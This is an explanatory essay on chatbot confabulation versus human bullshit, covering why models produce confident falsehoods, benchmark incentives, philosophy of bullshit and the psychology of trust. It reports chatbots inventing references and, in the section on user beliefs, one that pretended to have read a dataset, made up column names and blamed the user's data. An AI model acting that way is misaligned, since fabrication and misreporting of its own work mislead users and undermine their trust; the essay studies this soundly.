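# Why confident falsehoods from chatbots can frustrate users more than human bullshit

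## What is chatbot confabulation, and how does it differ from human bullshit?

Chatbot confabulation is when a language model makes a fluent, confident and false statement with no sign that it is a guess. Most people call it hallucination. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to text on almost any subject. Their false statements usually look ordinary, such as a wrong date of birth or a court case that never took place. People also make confident statements without knowing or caring whether they are true, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt turned the everyday word for this, bullshit, into a technical term. Some users find the chatbot's version more maddening, perhaps because they expect software to be right and people to be fallible. It is not certain that chatbot errors are more frustrating, since some experiments find no difference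 between reactions to human and machine error, and many measure trust rather than frustration.

A researcher writing about night shifts and memory might ask a chatbot for a study to cite and get a journal article with authors, year, volume and page numbers. She spends half an hour looking for it, but it does not exist. Later she mentions a well-known article on the same topic to a colleague, who says he has read it and that the sample is rather small. He has never opened it. The chatbot made up an article, while the colleague only pretended to have read a real one, and she spent half an hour searching because of the chatbot's answer. These differences could explain some of the difference in her reaction, regardless of whether the falsehood came from a person or a chatbot.

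The invented article closely resembles errors that chatbots make in real use. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, year and university, and none got the title or year right.

### How a model comes to output confident falsehoods

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. To answer a question, it computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of the likeliest to the text and repeats. Models learn spelling, grammar and the layout of a reference very well because these follow regular patterns, but there is no such pattern to who published what in which volume. A model with no record of a suitable article can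 therefore produce a perfectly formatted reference to one.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. The proof assumes that there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and that the model's probabilities are about right on average, as pretraining tends to make them. Birthdays fit the first assumption well because there are 364 wrong dates for every correct one and no rule to tell them apart. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

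In the second stage, post-training, developers try to turn this predictor into a truthful and useful assistant, but most of the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. These tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has a one-in-365 chance of being right, while leaving the answer blank earns nothing.

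Kalai and colleagues propose to write a confidence threshold *t* into each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip; Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, have 3.) Say that the chatbot's best attempt at a reference for the researcher has a 10% chance of being a real article. Under the usual marking the attempt is worth 0.1 points and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so the attempt is the better choice. Under the threshold rule the attempt is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6, and the chatbot does better to abstain.

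Developers also train models on people's ratings of competing answers. This encourages models to sound confident, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that this does not make confabulation inevitable, because a model need not answer every input. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never confabulate, but it would have little use. The two positions are compatible, and they leave developers to choose how often a model should decline to answer.

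### How often it happens

Two tests of factual knowledge show the effect of that choice. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and OpenAI published results for two of its own models in 2025. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. The approximate figures below are derived from the company's published scores for one model from Anthropic (Claude) and one from Google (Gemini).

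| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

o4-mini ranks above its rival and Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first when models are judged only by their share of right answers. But anyone who minds being misled would prefer the other model in each pair.

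Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right. The lowest rate in October 2026 was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5, up 14 points. The model therefore gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not to half of all questions.

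Scores have risen quickly since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, when even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones and scored just above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, on a version without the questions that the testers removed because they had become too easy.

The questions are difficult by design, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Two other projects come closer to everyday conditions. Journalists at 22 public service media organisations put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and marked more than 3,000 answers. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reported that about 45% had at least one significant issue, a figure that includes poor sourcing and missing context. Factual inaccuracy affected 20%, and those chatbots are now more than a year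 old. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, but also presented outdated figures as current and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often false answers came with a warning, which neither earlier project did. They gave five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version with the key detail removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong.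 Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but a user who relied on hedges to spot errors would have missed most of them. The study included no leading commercial models, and its instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have removed some hedges.

### Bullshit, lies and honest mistakes

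Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes bullshit from lies and honest mistakes. A liar wants the hearer to believe something the liar thinks is false, so he has to keep track of the truth to avoid saying it. A person who makes an honest mistake is trying to say something true but gets it wrong. A bullshitter wants to create an effect, such as seeming well read, and hides the fact that he does not care whether what he says is true.

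The colleague lied when he said "I have read it", because he knew that he had not. His remark that "the sample is rather small" was bullshit, because he had no idea whether it was true and did not care. It would still be bullshit if the sample turned out to be small. People often let such remarks pass, largely because of the relationships involved.

The word "confabulation" comes from neurology and psychiatry. Some patients with brain damage give false accounts of their own lives without meaning to deceive and without noticing that anything is wrong. A man with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, may describe his morning at the office when he has been on a hospital ward for a month. Clinicians distinguish confabulations provoked by a question from those that patients volunteer. The chatbot's article resembles the provoked kind, because the model was asked for an item it didn't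 have and produced a plausible one. But the patient sincerely believes his account, while it is far from clear that a chatbot is sincere or insincere about anything.

### The dispute over words

In "ChatGPT is Bullshit" (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that chatbot falsehoods should be called "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense, rather than "hallucinations". They restated the case for general readers in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They point out that when Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, a normally reliable capacity for representing the world has gone wrong. In their view, a chatbot has no such capacity because it only ever produces text that sounds human. The process is the same whether the text is true or false, so they say "it's bullshitting even when it says true things". On their account,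 ChatGPT was working as usual in 2023 when it gave a lawyer citations of court cases that did not exist.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. The colleague's remark about the sample was hard bullshit, since he wanted the researcher to think that he was reporting on his reading. A chatbot's output is at least soft bullshit, they argue, and perhaps hard as well, if its design can count as giving it intentions. They also have a practical reason for preferring "bullshit" to "hallucination". Talk of hallucination implies that the program has a mind that is briefly malfunctioning, and they fear that it shifts blame away from the people who build and use the program.

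*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature website, rejects describing language models as indifferent to the truth. It argues that indifference is an attitude, and that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. On this view, calling a language model indifferent is like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a chatbot is a bullshit machine because it cannot care. Their critic agrees that it cannot care, but concludes that the word "bullshit" therefore does not apply. The critic has the better reading of Frankfurt, whose bullshitter has aims and hides them. But the objection is weaker against a thinner version of soft bullshit, which requires only that nothing in how the words are produced depends on whether they are true.

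That thinner claim is partly empirical, and the evidence does not fully support it. Research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* found that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers are right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed, which reduced the number of wrong answers but also removed some right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only about one in nine of the questions it fails to get right. The output of such a model depends to some degree on how likely it is to be correct. That degree varies with training, so "indifferent to truth" describes some chatbots better than others.

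The philosophers Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry (2024) object to the metaphors of hallucinating, confabulating and bullshitting because all three describe a chatbot's error in terms that belong to minds. The objection is fair, since hallucination suggests perception, confabulation suggests a gap in memory, and bullshit suggests a motive. Yet users need some name for a false answer that looks exactly like a true one, and "error" is too broad because it also covers a false answer that came with a warning. "Confabulation" does little harm if it names a kind of output rather than a state of mind. Choosing that name doesn't settle whether users should also picture the model as a fallible person.

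### Frustration, anger and lost trust

When the researcher discovers that her article does not exist, she may react in several ways, and studies of chatbot errors do not all measure the same reaction. Psychologists often distinguish frustration from anger by what a person blames. The researcher is frustrated if something blocks her goal and she blames the situation, such as the difficulty of finding references or the fact that these tools make such errors. She is angry if she blames an agent who could have acted otherwise. People often use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech, and a questionnaire that asks only how annoyed she is cannot distinguish them either.

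If she catches the colleague bullshitting, she can be angry with him. When the chatbot gives her a falsehood, there may be nobody to be angry with, unless she blames the company that sells it or treats the program as an agent. She could therefore be angrier with the colleague even if the chatbot frustrates her more.

Dissatisfaction is milder than either. It is a judgment that the product did less than she wanted or expected, and she can make it without strong feeling.

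A user who loses trust in a chatbot is less ready to believe its next answer. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that, among people who use AI to look up facts, 35% of those who rarely or never encounter hallucinations rate chatbots at 6 or higher out of 10 for trust, compared with 21% of those who encounter them often. Catching falsehoods may well lower trust, but the survey cannot establish that, because people who distrust a chatbot probably also check it more and so catch more falsehoods.

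A user's reliance on a chatbot is what she does with it, which can differ from how much she says she trusts it. She may say in a survey that she no longer believes the chatbot, then ask it for another reference the same afternoon because the library catalogue is slower.

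## What do people expect of software, and do they expect the same of chatbots?

People type questions into a chatbot much as they do into a library catalogue. The catalogue can only return records that someone has entered, so the researcher looking for a study on night shifts has no reason to doubt that the articles it lists exist. If she expects the same of the chatbot, an invented article will shock her, whereas she already knows that colleagues bluff. This may be the simplest explanation of why the chatbot's falsehood would frustrate her more than a colleague's. It assumes that people expect software to be nearly perfect and that they think of chatbots as software of that kind, but both assumptions are only partly true.

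### The perfect automation schema

Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that automated systems almost never make mistakes, and that one that does is broken. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues introduced the idea in the early 2000s to explain the results of three experiments, which compared how nearly 275 students at Cameron University used advice from automated and human aids in a visual detection task. In questionnaires the students favoured the automated aids, but during the task they were more likely to neglect useful advice from an automated aid than from a human one. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that the students may have expected near perfection from a machine but not from a person, so the machine's mistakes counted more heavily against it.

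*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) later introduced a questionnaire for measuring the schema. One part measures high expectations, with items such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The other measures all-or-none thinking, with items such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) quotes both items. People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

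Huber and colleagues had people fill in a questionnaire measuring high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking about it, work with an imperfect automated aid, and report how much they trusted the aid. All-or-none thinkers lost more trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations did not predict the loss. The two measures correlated so weakly that the researchers suggested treating them as separate beliefs.

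Lyons and Guznov then found that people with high expectations trusted a machine more, and that all-or-none thinking made no difference. They ran two studies with a simulated robot and a third with F-16 pilots, whom they asked about a system that automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground. Their results may not contradict the 2015 finding, which concerns how far trust fell after an error rather than how much people trusted a machine. High expectations may set the starting level of trust, and all-or-none thinking the size of the drop. This explanation may be too simple, because in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of robots that assess threats, all-or-none thinkers trusted the robot less overall.

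The questionnaire is part of the problem. When Merritt and colleagues gave it to 475 online workers, the workers' answers to the items within each part were not very consistent, and the two parts correlated much more strongly than before. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues wrote a more consistent replacement, but it predicted trust and intentions to rely on a system about as well as the old one did.

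In the same survey of online workers, the average scores for high expectations (2.65) and all-or-none thinking (2.70) were both below the midpoint of 3, which fits the theory less well. The typical respondent leaned towards disagreeing that automation is always accurate and that one error means it is broken. Yet these people averaged 3.92 on a scale of general willingness to trust machines, so it seems that people can trust machines a good deal without thinking them perfect. The schema is better understood as something people hold to varying degrees than as something everybody believes.

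Experiments with AI advisers support the same conclusion. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports experiments in which people received advice on loans, X-ray images and a simulated chemical plant. The adviser was presented as an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. In all three settings people trusted the human most, and they were no more lenient towards the human after a failure. In the X-ray task they estimated the advisers' reliability at 77% on average, although the advice had been right at least 90% of the time. Rieger and colleagues suggest calling this pattern an "imperfect automation schema". They also point out that the humans in earlier studies were not experts. This probably matters, because people may well expect more of a computer than of a fellow student, but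 less than of a radiologist.

### The machine heuristic

Some people also assume that a machine will do a job objectively and precisely, a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested it in *Machine Heuristic* (2019) by having 160 people make airline reservations with either a machine agent or a human one. People gave their credit card details to the machine more readily. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, the type of agent made a difference only to people who already believed in the heuristic.

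A later article with almost the same title, *Machine heuristic* (2024), used three surveys of 1,129 people in total to build a seven-item scale. The labels people attach to machines include "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous". This mixture fits a distinction that Molina and Sundar draw in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2022) between a positive version of the shortcut, that machines are more accurate and precise than people, and a negative version, that they cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements. Users differ in which version they apply.

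The heuristic could also explain a reversal in the experiments by Rieger and colleagues. People trusted the human expert more than the machine for advice on loans, but they would rather have a machine than a human decide on their own loan application. The researchers suggest that people being judged want consistency and no personal bias, and presume that machines offer both.

For chatbots, this suggests that the kind of error matters. If a chatbot writes a clumsy letter of condolence, it has failed at something that many people never thought machines could do. But people expect machines to get records right, and a reference with authors, year, volume and page numbers is a record. The researcher could be sceptical of AI in general and still be surprised that a computer got a citation wrong.

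### Why one error can count for more against a calculator

It can be perfectly reasonable to judge one mistake by a machine more harshly than one mistake by a person. Suppose that the researcher picks up a pocket calculator. She is 99% sure that it is sound, in which case it never errs, and she allows a 1% chance that it is broken, in which case it errs half the time. The chance that its next answer is wrong is

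0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Now the calculator shows 54 for 7 × 8, and she is certain that she pressed the right keys. A working calculator never does this, so hers must be broken. After this one error, she puts the chance that its next answer is wrong at 50%, a hundred times her earlier estimate.

Suppose next that she asks a colleague for facts. She thinks it 80% likely that he is competent and errs 10% of the time, and 20% likely that he is poor and errs 30% of the time. The chance that his next answer is wrong is

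0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14, or 14%.

He gets something wrong. Of that 14%, 6 points came from the possibility that he is poor, so the chance that he is poor rises from 20% to 6/14, about 43%. The chance that his next answer is wrong becomes

0.57 × 0.1 + 0.43 × 0.3 ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

She has learned something about him, but not much, because competent people make mistakes too.

Both parts of the perfect automation schema appear in the calculator example. High expectations correspond to the low starting figure of 0.5%. All-or-none thinking is the assumption that a sound machine never errs, and it causes most of the rise in her figure after an error. If she allows that even a sound calculator gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, with everything else unchanged, her starting figure is still low, at about 1.5%. But an error now leaves only a one-in-three chance that the calculator is broken, and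 the chance that its next answer is wrong rises to about 17% instead of 50%.

| What she believes beforehand | Chance of a wrong answer before | Chance after one error |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator, and sound ones never err | 0.5% | 50% |
| Calculator, and sound ones err 1% of the time | 1.5% | 17% |
| Colleague, competent or poor | 14% | 19% |

This agrees with Huber and colleagues' finding that all-or-none thinking predicted the loss of trust and high expectations did not. The numbers are invented, and nobody does these sums in their head, but the example shows that someone can throw away a calculator after one error and keep consulting a colleague after several without being unfair to either.

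### Why a chatbot is not a calculator

A calculator is either working or broken, and a wrong sum shows that it is broken. A chatbot produces invented references in the same way as true ones, so an invented article doesn't show that the chatbot is broken. Chance also affects which likely continuation ends up in the answer, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The same question can therefore get a right answer in the morning and a wrong one in the afternoon, even though nothing has broken in between.

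How likely an answer is to be wrong also depends heavily on the question. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 2% of questions about well-known facts and 60% of requests for obscure references. The researcher catches it inventing an article and reasons as she did about the calculator, so she now expects half of its answers to be wrong. Her estimate is far too high if she next asks for the capital of Peru, where the error rate is still 2%, and slightly too low if she asks for another obscure reference.

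A chatbot's correct answers mislead her too. A broken calculator that gets half its sums wrong has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten right. If there was a 1% chance that hers was broken, ten right answers reduce it to about one in 100,000, and she can stop checking. But ten right answers from a chatbot about capital cities would be almost no evidence that its next reference is real.

The colleague's calculation fits a chatbot better, since it allows for a useful source that errs now and then. But it also uses the same error rate for all questions. For a chatbot, she would need at least one rate for each kind of question, and she would have to learn which questions belong together, perhaps by getting some of them wrong.

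### What users think a chatbot is

Few users have been told any of this, and many think the chatbot looks things up. In 2023, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* reported interviews about how people thought ChatGPT produced its answers. Some described something close to magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Others pictured a "super searcher" that looks for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. A third group pictured a "stochastic parrot", a critics' phrase for a program that strings words together by probability. This third view is the closest to how a model works.

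Some people still see chatbots as super searchers. American women who used chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health often assumed that the system rephrased online sources or searched databases, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). This assumption is now sometimes right, because many chatbots can search the web. A chatbot that does so may well be summarising real pages, but an answer given without a search comes from patterns learned in training and can look just the same.

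Conversation logs offer a view of what people do with these beliefs. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, which people had held with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot could only read and write text. With the help of language models the researchers picked out likely cases, checked each by hand, and ended up with 754 conversations. In 450 of these, a user asked for something that presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked:

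- 221 expected it to read a web page or another online resource
- 85 treated it as a calculator
- 84 expected it to run a program
- 62 asked for a picture, a plot or some other output that was not text

A few others expected it to remember earlier conversations or to access the user's computer. These requests appear in only about 4% of all the conversations, and some users may only have been testing what the chatbot could do. Many current chatbots can search the web and run code, so some of these requests would now succeed. But users' beliefs are visible in the logs only when they show up in a request. If a user thinks the chatbot consults a database to answer an ordinary question, nothing in the text will show it.

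O'Brien and colleagues also cite research on an information-finding assistant whose users expected it to follow rigid rules, such as decision trees or database lookups. This is close to what people expect of a calculator. A program that follows fixed rules gives the same output every time, and when the output is wrong, somebody can find and fix the fault. *PatchLens* (2026) includes a quiz for non-experts that asks why a chatbot without a search tool might cite a court case that does not exist. The wrong answers include that it retrieved the wrong database entry and that it had a temporary glitch. These answers are only guesses about the mistakes people might make, but they fit the expectation of database lookups and all-or-none thinking fairly well.

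Other users see chatbots as more like people. Researchers often ask for metaphors because people struggle to describe their view of a new technology directly. *From tools to thieves* (2025) describes how some people see AI as a tool, others as an assistant or companion, and many as a threat to their livelihoods. Over time, the metaphors have become warmer and more humanlike. Lin reports that perceived human-likeness has been rising in nationally representative studies, and that these metaphors matter for whether people trust and adopt AI.

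Users can see a chatbot as both a person and a machine. One heavy user interviewed for *Beyond Tools* (2025) valued ChatGPT for its "perseverance", a word normally used of people, but also for being rational where people give inconsistent advice, which is the machine heuristic. Other interviewees regarded language models as "average and general decision-makers". One of them, who felt that his social understanding was below average, was glad of an average opinion. Someone who wants an average opinion has little reason to be outraged when it is wrong, but a user who admires the chatbot as a rational and consistent machine has more reason to be disappointed.

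People also expect different things of the same kind of product. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024), some people expected a chatbot's information to be "100% correct", and others expected to "go round in circles". Such beliefs most affected the conversations and people's ratings of the system when it did not behave as they had expected. The expectancy-violation explanation would predict this, although the ratings covered usability, reliability and trust, not frustration.

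### Where these beliefs come from

Search engines are the obvious source of the database picture. People have spent decades typing in questions and getting back published material. That material was often wrong, but a search engine never led anyone to an article that nobody had written. People learned something similar from older software. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies which found that people who wrote their own spreadsheets were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a correct one. Merely seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it.

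In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* explains that a natural-language conversation invites people to reason about a machine as they would about someone they are talking to, by asking, listening and adjusting. It describes an experiment in which people gave more weight to ChatGPT's numerical estimates when an explanation in words came with them.

A chatbot's prose can make it seem both neutral and human. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that chatbots seem neutral because they use an encyclopaedic tone, frequently refer to "studies", and lack the race, gender and class that people notice in a human adviser. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) adds that users tend to trust answers more when the language is fluent, extensive and seemingly human, even if the facts are wrong.

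The evidence on marketing is thinner, and much of it concerns names. One person interviewed for *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants* (2024) objected to calling language models "assistants" because the label leads people to think the model "knows" things in a real-world sense. Products with similar interfaces also differ in what they can do, sometimes depending on what the customer pays. OpenAI first offered Python code execution as an option for paying subscribers, so the belief that ChatGPT could run code could be true for one user and false for another.

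Chatbots also confirm users' false beliefs about what chatbots can do. In the logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied, the chatbot explicitly said it lacked an ability in only about a quarter of the conversations in which someone expected web access. In others, it offered "key points" as if it had read the page. One user gave it the address of a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse the data. The chatbot could not open the file, so it made up names for some of the columns. When the program failed, the chatbot told the user to make sure those columns existed in the dataset. Anyone who believed the chatbot had read the file would have looked for the fault in their own data.

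### Do users still expect perfection?

People's expectations of perfection should be strongest before they have used a system. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* argues that people commonly assume machines are perfect when they know nothing about how they behave, and suggests that this may partly explain why many early ChatGPT users trusted invented references. By 2026, most regular users have had plenty of time to learn that chatbots make mistakes.

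*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, found that people adjusted their expectations with experience and often verified answers that mattered to their work or their lives. They usually accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. They may have done so even though they knew the answers could be wrong, since checking takes time and a mistake about a minor matter does little harm.

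In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), three quarters of the participants had used language models frequently or very frequently in the previous week. They thought well of the models, but their trust depended on the task. One participant, who gave the model only manageable pieces of work, said, "I don't expect [it] to just give me the full answer". Another used it "without doubt" for questions about syntax, the grammar of a programming language, because they had repeatedly seen it do well on them.

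Neither participant believed that automation is perfect, but the second believed something close to that about one kind of task. This narrower expectation may be the one that matters for invented references. Users probably judge how easy a task is partly by how easy it is for people and older software. Copying out a reference is easy for anyone who has the article and trivial for a catalogue, but it can be among the hardest things for a model working from memory to get right. The researcher may therefore agree that chatbots make mistakes and still not expect one in a reference.

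People who know that errors are likely can still miss them. The participants in *Plausibility as Failure* knew the purpose of the experiment and still missed some of the errors in the answers they read. These studies also apply more to practised users than to first-time users, and how people explain a false answer depends on how much they know about the technology.

Better models could also bring the old expectation back. Merritt and colleagues review experiments in which people doing several tasks at once monitored automation less carefully when it was highly reliable. In their own survey, people with higher expectations of automation said they would monitor it less. If chatbot users behave the same way, those with the most accurate models will come across fewer falsehoods but be less prepared for each one.

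## Why do people tolerate bullshit from one another, and what is missing when a chatbot does it?

High expectations of software could explain why an invented article upsets the researcher, but not why she lets her colleague's bluff pass. Expecting people to bluff is not enough to explain her tolerance, because people resent many things they expect, such as late trains.

In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt (1988) writes that people tend to meet bullshit with "an impatient or irritated shrug", whereas lies often leave them feeling violated or outraged. He suggests that people may be less inclined to take bullshit as a personal affront, but otherwise leaves the explanation "as an exercise for the reader".

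### How lenient people are

Frankfurt is comparing bullshit with lies, so people may still dislike bullshit or refuse to forgive it. In one of his main examples, Fania Pascal told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a run-over dog, and he was disgusted because she could not know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt finds this absurdly intolerant, since she was probably only trying to be colourful. His explanation is that Wittgenstein took the remark as a serious description, and it was too specific for someone who was making it up.

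In a bull session, by contrast, friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to what they say. Tolerance seems to depend partly on what the listener wants from the conversation. The colleague mentioned the sample in passing, and the researcher had no plans to use what he said. She would probably have been much less tolerant if she had asked him for a reference and he had made one up.

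John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, has found that people judge bullshitting less harshly than lying. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes three later experiments by Petrocelli and two colleagues on what people believe. In one, 204 students rated 42 statements, half of them false, attributed to an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter. They believed the average person most, the bullshitter less and the liar least. It is reasonable to believe a bullshitter more than a liar, because a bullshitter may happen to be right.

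In the other two experiments, students read some statements more than once, which tends to make a statement feel truer. Those who learned only afterwards that the writer had been lying corrected for this effect, but those who learned that the writer had no regard for the truth went on believing the repeated falsehoods. In the last experiment, the researchers told 318 students that exactly half of the statements were lies, bullshit, or simply false, depending on the group. The groups were still not quite equal, since some of the bullshit could be true. Petrocelli cautions that he tested the effect of a label, not of anyone's actual behaviour.

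People hold bullshit against the speaker too. The students trusted the bullshitter less than the average person. According to Poynter (2018), Petrocelli kept the word out of his earlier questionnaires partly because he doubted that people would admit to bullshitting, so they presumably know that others disapprove. Some apparent tolerance may just be good manners, and a listener who keeps quiet may still think less of the speaker. Jarrett (2018) reports in *The results are in from the first study* that Petrocelli has warned that calling out bullshit can be a "conversation killer".

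### Why people bullshit, and why others excuse it

Those earlier questionnaires came from two experiments on what leads people to bullshit. In the first, 594 online participants read that a man named Jim had quit a city council race, and could list five possible reasons why. Petrocelli varied three things. Half of the participants first read 13 facts about Jim, half were told that they did not have to give any reasons, and half were told that judges who knew Jim extremely well would score their answers. Participants then rated how much they had cared about evidence when answering.

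People reported bullshitting more when they knew nothing about Jim, when they felt obliged to answer, and when they did not expect a knowledgeable audience. Obligation was the stronger influence. Uninformed people who felt obliged to answer reported bullshitting a lot even when they expected the judges to be knowledgeable.

In the second experiment, 234 psychology students defended their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected a sociology professor to read what they wrote. Students admitted to the least bullshitting when they thought the professor disagreed with them, and to more when they thought he agreed or when they hadn't heard about a professor.

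Both experiments relied on people's ratings of their own answers, and little was at stake. Schley (2018), in *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?*, adds that Petrocelli did not account for differences in cognitive ability. But the results fit everyday experience and suggest one reason for leniency. Most people know how it feels to be asked about something they haven't read, so they can attribute a bluff to an awkward moment.

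Some bullshit is also meant kindly. In *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020) asked people in the United States and Canada how often they bullshit in various situations, and found two types. Persuasive bullshitting is meant to impress people or win them over. Evasive bullshitting avoids a direct answer. One of the evasive items, reproduced by PsyToolkit, is "When a direct answer would hurt another person's feelings". Littrell told PsyPost (2021) that people who bullshit evasively often do so for prosocial reasons.

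In a sample of 361 people, those who did more persuasive bullshitting were more likely to claim knowledge of things that do not exist. In another sample of 317, persuasive bullshitters also told more lies meant to harm or get back at someone. Evasive bullshitting had neither link once Littrell and colleagues controlled for the persuasive type. But frequent bullshitters of both types lied more often, with a correlation of 0.65 between overall bullshitting and lying. People who excuse a bluffer because they think he isn't a liar may often be wrong.

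The colleague's remark was the persuasive type of bullshit, meant to make him seem well read, and the researcher could see that and perhaps forgive it. The review *Bullshitting and bullibility* (2024) describes people as bullshitting when they are obliged to have an opinion on something they know too little about. A language model is in a similar position on the usual tests, which give no credit for "I don't know". But a user who receives an invented article sees no awkward moment or tactful motive behind it, so the usual excuses do not come to mind.

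### How listeners discount a bluffer

The researcher can also protect herself from a bluffing colleague. He may hesitate, and she knows that he studies memory rather than sleep, likes to seem well read, and has bluffed before. She also knows whether being caught would embarrass him, which matters because people bullshit less when they expect a critical reader. She can therefore give his remark about the sample very little weight, so it does her almost no harm if it is false.

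A speaker who sounds certain invites listeners to skip this discounting, but loses credibility if he turns out to be wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In their study, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript, in which a key witness was either certain or unsure (Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*). When the witness made no mistake, the students found the certain one more credible. In half of the versions, the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, and the students who read those found the certain one less credible.

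In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from further experiments that people judge a source by its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A witness can make a mistake and stay credible if she was unsure about that point.

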